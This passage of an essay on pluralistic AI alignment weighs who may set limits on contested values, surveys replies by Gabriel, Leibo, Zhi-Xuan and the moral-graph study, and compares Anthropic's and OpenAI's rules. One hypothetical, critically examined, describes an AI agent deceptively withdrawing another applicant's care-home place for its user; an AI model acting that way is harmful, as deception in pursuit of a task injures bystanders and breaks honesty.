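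This is a reason to limit what a vote can decide, but not a reason to let the company set the limits alone. Developers can be prejudiced or mistaken too, and they have a financial interest in the result. Mushkani would exclude demands that deny other people equal standing, remove their legal rights or enable targeted harm. Whoever excludes a demand should say what it was, why they excluded it and who made the decision. They should also record dissent where that is safe and allow an appeal. A participant who rejects equal standing could appeal, but she would have to argue under a rule she does not accept.

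## Whether plural alignment rests on a single account of the good

A person who denies that people have equal standing may complain that the organisers of a public process excluded her view before it began. Her complaint applies to pluralistic alignment in general. Developers who want to serve people with differing values still have to exclude some demands, and their reasons for doing so seem to come from one view of how people should live. How serious this is depends on why alignment should be plural.

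### The argument for plural alignment

The argument has three premises:

1. Informed people who reason in good faith disagree about what makes a life good.
2. It is wrong to impose one account of the good on people who reasonably reject it.
3. Developers who align a widely used AI system with one account of the good impose that account on other people.

The conclusion is that developers should make such systems plural.

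Gabriel doubts that any existing moral theory is the whole truth, because each one either has very counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much open. But his argument against building a single theory into AI doesn't depend on this doubt. Even if a company had found the true theory, it could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. If it built the theory into a powerful technology anyway, it would subject people to values they did not share, which Gabriel thinks could lead to domination.

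The premises imply only that developers should not align a widely used system with a single account of the good. Developers could also comply by building narrower tools. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a program such as a theorem prover does a limited task and then stops, so it raises few disputes about how to live. For a general chatbot, the argument must also assume that some plural design would impose less on people than a single account does.

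### Agreement after reflection

Some AI researchers think better reasoning would end the disagreement. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. On this view, a daughter and her brother who disagree about the care home may not have thought about it long enough.

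Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the assumption that people would come to agree under ideal conditions, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They observe that many disagreements persist when people have more education, more information and more time to think. This is a good reason not to expect agreement soon. It is weaker evidence about whether people would agree under ideal conditions, since nobody has ever been in them, but people who expect convergence have no better evidence.

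Developers can mostly avoid this dispute. They have to release a chatbot before humanity has finished reflecting, so they could only guess what people would eventually agree on, and those who reasonably rejected the guess could still object to having it imposed on them. The possibility of future agreement is a better reason to keep a system correctable than to build in a guess. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same.

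### What is wrong with imposing a view

Governments often impose contested views, for instance when they make school compulsory or forbid polygamy. Someone who thinks public institutions should promote good lives may ask why AI developers should not do the same.

One answer is that companies lack the authority to decide. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, and none makes the answer politically legitimate. These failings are separate, since a chatbot could give the daughter the right advice about her mother and she could still ask what entitled its developer to settle the matter.

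A harder problem is that some people reject the premise. A well-informed and sincere believer may think that the true religion should govern public life, even if some people don't accept it. If he is reasonable, developers who act on the premise are imposing it on him. A follower of Rawls could reply that reasonable people are willing to live with others on fair terms, and that this believer is not. The reply makes the premise consistent, but "reasonable" now requires a moral commitment to fair terms, which the believer does not share, as well as being informed and reasoning in good faith.

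### A market of models

Another reply is that nobody has to use a particular chatbot. If a Catholic order, a secular charity and a Confucian academy each offered a chatbot that argued from a single outlook, users could choose between them, and none of the three would impose its outlook on anyone. Leibo and colleagues also favour many specialised systems over one that must suit everybody, partly for the practical reason that a system that has to be acceptable in every setting tends to be bland. A comedy writer may want a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.

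This reply has two weaknesses. First, few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the charity and the academy would probably adapt someone else's and inherit some of its leanings. Second, Gabriel compares AI with the internet, whose original design still matters everywhere even though many governments have tried to control it locally.

The other weakness is that people often choose a system for someone else. The daughter picks a chatbot for her mother, and a hospital buys software that affects its patients. In a 2022 article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argued that norms of justice apply to AI when it helps to shape society's main institutions. He thinks developers in those settings must be able to justify a system publicly, and that the system must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst off.

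The third premise is therefore true of some systems but not others. A person who chooses a chatbot to help her pray has had nothing imposed on her, but a government system that handles someone's benefits claim may well have been imposed on him. A market also needs rules about what companies may sell. A law against chatbots that coach husbands in controlling their wives would need a justification, which some husbands would reject, reasonably or not.

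### The regress objection

Every form of pluralism requires somebody to set a standard, for example by deciding which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to permit, which population to match or whose ratings count.

Suppose a chatbot presents the view that children owe their parents care, but leaves out the view that a widow must obey her eldest son. The developer may justify the omission by saying that a widow is entitled to run her own life. This justification comes from liberalism, the view that people are free and equal and may choose how to live. The eldest son could fairly ask why a supposedly plural system has adopted liberalism.

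The developer could let the public decide, but she would still have to choose who votes, on which questions and by what rule. Gabriel, who takes democratic approaches seriously, concedes that this raises "the prospect of regress". Requiring a fair vote does not help much, because people also disagree about fairness. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. The mother's claim to stay in her home seems stronger than her son's claim to save money, so giving them one vote each could be unfair on this theory. But judging the strength of their claims requires a view about how much a home matters.

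Leibo and colleagues add that principles that look neutral bring in assumptions from particular traditions. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should avoid harm, for example, but some families would count a daughter's open disobedience as a harm and others would not.

The objection shows that plural alignment is not neutral, but it is less successful in showing that plural alignment rests on a single account of the good. Such an account would settle whether safety matters more than independence in the daughter's case. A rule that competent adults decide for themselves leaves that open, as UrbanSim's three supported values left open whether a region should build a motorway. The rule still makes some ways of life harder to maintain. A community that depends on obedience to elders may lose members if a chatbot tells its young people that they are free to leave. A standard should therefore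 be judged by how much it assumes and how many people could accept it, and the main replies to the objection differ in both respects.

### Principles that everyone could accept

In reply, Gabriel looks for principles that people can accept for different reasons, as in an overlapping consensus, without first agreeing on the true morality. He calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical". One of his methods is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society, so they cannot favour themselves.

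Gabriel expects that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They would probably also want opportunities for human control. More tentatively, he suggests that they might require AI to give the greatest benefit to the worst off. Someone who did not know whether she was the mother or the daughter would presumably want the chatbot to ask about the mother's wishes and refuse to help deceive her. It is much less clear how much risk of falling she would accept to stay at home.

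A devout person may object that a choice she would make without her faith has no authority over her. The veil of ignorance hides her faith because Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and that nobody should be able to impose a view on others. This conviction is the liberal assumption we would expect to find if the regress objection is right.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop the reply in *A Matter of Principle?*. In their view, two common targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They also think neither target takes seriously the need to justify the system's operation to the people it influences. They argue that developers should instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes. Developers would then owe a justification even to people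 whom a market ignores, such as the mother whose daughter chose the chatbot.

Gabriel and Keeling's account depends heavily on the word "fair", and a man who thinks women should have no say will not accept a process that gives them one. They could challenge him to justify his alternative to the women it would silence. That is a good challenge, but it will persuade him only if he already thinks he owes them a justification.

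### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask a narrower question: whether people who disagree about the good life can still agree about what makes a good AI assistant, as they often do about what makes a good nurse or interpreter. Preference training already works partly this way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it, so developers are training models towards the norms of a role, even if they call these norms preferences.

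On their account, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person values. It recognises that some options may be incomparable, and then helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values and leaves them room to change, but does not manipulate them. It also respects other people and might refuse a request to harm them directly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is far less obvious how to assist several people whose values conflict. They propose mutually agreed norms that differ for different kinds of system. This is a promising way to reduce disagreement, because families could agree on how a care-advice chatbot should behave without agreeing on what children owe their parents.

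However, ideas about what a role requires have changed over time. For centuries, many people thought that a good servant obeyed his master and a good wife her husband. An assistant that respects autonomy reflects a different ideal, which not everyone shares. Requiring agreement helps exclude oppressive roles, but only if the servant's agreement counts as much as the master's.

### Human rights as a minimum

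A developer could assume less by asking only that a system respect human rights. Gabriel notes that people have defended these rights from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Some defend them because they believe human life is sacred, while others see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, or as a proven way to reduce suffering.

The most widely accepted rights give the least guidance. A right against violence would forbid an agent from helping to lock the mother in her room, but would not settle whether a chatbot should recommend a care home. Rights to goods such as health care give developers more to aim for but are less widely accepted. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

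Broad agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them, and regions including Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

A minimum of this kind ends the regress at a point on which many traditions already agree. It still excludes the people who reject it, but everyone else has to accept less than a full liberal theory would require. However, it leaves open most of the questions people put to a chatbot.

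### Managing disagreement without expecting it to end

Leibo and colleagues think the search for common foundations is a mistake. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, held together by conventions, courts, negotiation and habits of compromise. A legislature whose members have opposed values can still pass laws as long as they follow its procedures. Leibo and colleagues therefore think developers should ask how people can live together, and treat a chatbot's failures as behaviour inappropriate in a particular setting.

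They propose four design principles. AI systems should have more information about their context and keep learning from approval and disapproval, communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, and many overlapping bodies should share authority. Under this approach, a religious care home and a secular one could use the same underlying model with different rules, and neither would have to persuade the other.

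The approach requires less agreement than the alternatives, but a stable society can still be very unjust. Leibo and colleagues themselves list coercion and inertia among the things that can keep a society stable. A community's rules may persist because the people they hurt cannot leave, and a chatbot adapted to those rules would make the situation worse.

They let communities adapt AI only within "broader societal constraints", and they accept that coexistence often relies on widely held norms such as the condemnation of war crimes. They defend these norms as practical means of protecting pluralism, not as timeless truths. But someone must judge whether a rule works, and their measure seems to be peaceful coexistence. They acknowledge that many cultures place sacred values above survival. Peace is a modest goal that most people share, but using it as the measure still reflects a view about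 what matters.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) are more optimistic about agreement. They look for values that people judge to be improvements on others. They do not average people's values or look for statements that opposing groups both support, because they think either approach would leave out what people learn as they become wiser.

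They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice and considers part of living well, not merely useful. In their method, a chatbot interviews each participant about a situation until it can write such a list on a "values card". Suppose the daughter says, "Mum has to be safe." The chatbot might ask what she looks for when she tries to keep someone safe. She might answer that she looks for signs that her mother is frightened and for chances to reassure her.

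A language model then writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the earlier one or balance it with something else. If a majority agree that the person became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows form a "moral graph", and an algorithm developed for ranking web pages finds the values that the most important arrows lead to.

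The study tested the method on 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose between three situations: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, and a question about weapons at the Capitol riot. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

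These are impressive figures for such divisive subjects, but the method encourages agreement. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also exclude slogans such as "Abortion is murder" from the graph and ask about the personal values behind them. Some people who use that phrase may be repeating a slogan, but others mean that abortion kills a child. A card about compassion or wise mentors could describe how these people treat others but omit the claim that others dispute.

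Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that the graph can reveal expertise without anyone choosing the experts. The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among 60 participants who said they had considered or had an abortion, and it rose in the ranking as more people took part. But only 22% of those 60 expressed it, so its rise does not show that experience leads people to one answer.

The method also needs a standard, because participants must accept that moral change can be progress and that a majority can recognise it. It leaves some conflicts unresolved, and Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models or a vote for disputes that are really about power. They had tested the method only on Americans and had not yet trained a model on the graph. If people in Nigeria, China and the United States drew the same arrows, that would challenge the first premise much more strongly.

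### A tradition that denies women equal standing

An example makes the differences between these replies clearer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to advise her as a teacher in her religious community would, and the community holds that a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job. A faithful answer would tell her to ask him. If the chatbot refused or lectured her about equality, it would treat her as unable to choose her own faith.

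Her request may also reflect a lack of alternatives in her life, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell legitimate from illegitimate changes in what someone values. The chatbot could answer in the community's terms, say whose view it is giving and mention any teachers in the tradition who disagree. A chatbot based on the American moral graph might instead steer her towards informed autonomy, even though she had asked for something else.

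Suppose her husband asks the chatbot how to stop her from taking the job. He belongs to the same tradition, but he wants to use the chatbot against someone who has not asked for its advice. Under Leibo and colleagues' principles, the community might adapt the chatbot to help him, unless the wider society's limits prevented it. Gabriel would allow designers to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even practices that most people in a society support.

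The chatbot should refuse to help the husband, but the refusal is hard to justify without assuming that his wife's standing is equal to his. He is right that the system is not neutral between their views. Developers should admit this, since letting his values decide how she may live would not be neutral either.

### A factual dispute presented as one of values

Suppose a son tells a chatbot that his family believes in herbal medicine, and asks it to respect their values by helping his mother replace her blood pressure tablets with herbs. The chatbot should use evidence to answer whether the herbs can replace the tablets, just as it should for the claim that vaccines cause autism. The family's values should affect only the decision about what to do. For example, the mother may know that stopping the tablets raises her risk of a stroke and still prefer to avoid their side effects.

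Leibo and colleagues resist this division, arguing that norms for evaluating evidence vary between cultures as much as other norms do. They propose not to assume convergence on any kind of question. Communities do trust different authorities, which is a good reason to explain the evidence in more than one way. But the mother's risk of a stroke doesn't depend on which authority her family trusts. Leibo and colleagues also accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, likely including this one.

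A test of neutrality can wrongly favour a less informative answer. CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" for controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, in equal percentages. Suppose 90% of people who trust the tablets approve of an accurate answer, but only 30% of those who trust the herbs do. A vaguer answer gets 55% approval from each side. Requiring equal approval favours the vaguer answer, although the mother learns less from it about her risk.

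The definition is sensible for disputes over values, such as whether taxes should be higher. Someone must first decide whether a question is a dispute over values, and this requires standards of evidence. Those standards may be controversial, but they are not an account of the good, so the regress objection goes too far if it treats every standard as a moral one.

### An agent whose task harms a bystander

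Suppose the daughter tells an AI agent to get her mother into a popular care home quickly. The agent pretends to represent another applicant and withdraws his application. It has followed the daughter's instructions and may even have served her values, but the other applicant has lost his place.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with society's. A system can be socially misaligned because its operator breaks existing norms, or because the norms do not yet cover a harm that new AI capabilities make possible. The false withdrawal breaks an existing norm against deception. If thousands of agents each reserved places in 20 homes and cancelled 19 of them at the last moment, they might break no rule but leave other families unable to find a place.

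Most of the replies lead to similar conclusions about the false withdrawal. Gabriel and Keeling would ask how anyone could justify it to the other applicant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not expect a good assistant to do it. Leibo and colleagues could object that it undermines an institution that people with different values rely on. None of these replies depends on what the two families think about old age, and the other applicant could object without being a liberal.

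The mass reservations are harder. Limiting each family to three reservations would be simple, but it would put a woman who has just broken her hip on the same footing as someone planning for next year. Giving priority to urgent cases would reflect the strength of people's claims, but would require an agreed measure of urgency. People could probably accept either rule more easily than no rule at all, and a care home could change the rule if it worked badly.

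### Two developers' rules for contested questions

AI companies have to settle such questions before philosophers agree on them. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. On these questions, Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people will not like it.

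The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are similar in practice. Under them, OpenAI's models should describe the significant views fairly and generally take no side on moral questions, but they should say that clear violations of human rights are wrong. Under either document, the son who asks about herbs should get the evidence, and the daughter who asks about the care home should get the considerations on both sides.

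Users can change much of how either company's models respond, for instance by asking for the best case for one position or for how a tradition would answer. Businesses that build products on the models can make further changes, for instance to create a tool for practising debates. Both companies set some limits that neither users nor businesses can remove, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits are few, and most decisions about harm to other people depend on the model's judgment or on more detailed rules. The model would therefore refuse the husband who wants to keep his wife from working only if it judged his request harmful enough.

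The companies justify even-handedness differently. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides and so keeps some opinions private. This resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' appeal to the norms of a role. Under the constitution, Claude should also act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, which is closer to Gabriel's view. OpenAI appeals to intellectual freedom and worries that a widely used assistant that avoided certain topics could shut some views out of public life. This is close to the premise that a widely used system can impose a view on people. OpenAI's exception for human rights works as a minimum standard.

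Many societies have judges and mediators, but they normally answer to a court, a legislature or the parties who appointed them. Claude answers to Anthropic first, and public-input exercises have let outsiders give advice without giving them the final say. The comparison therefore supports the model's reticence better than the company's authority to define that reticence. A user who thinks one of the fixed limits is wrong can ask Claude or ChatGPT to make the strongest case for her objection, but she has no right to a reply from the company that wrote the limit.
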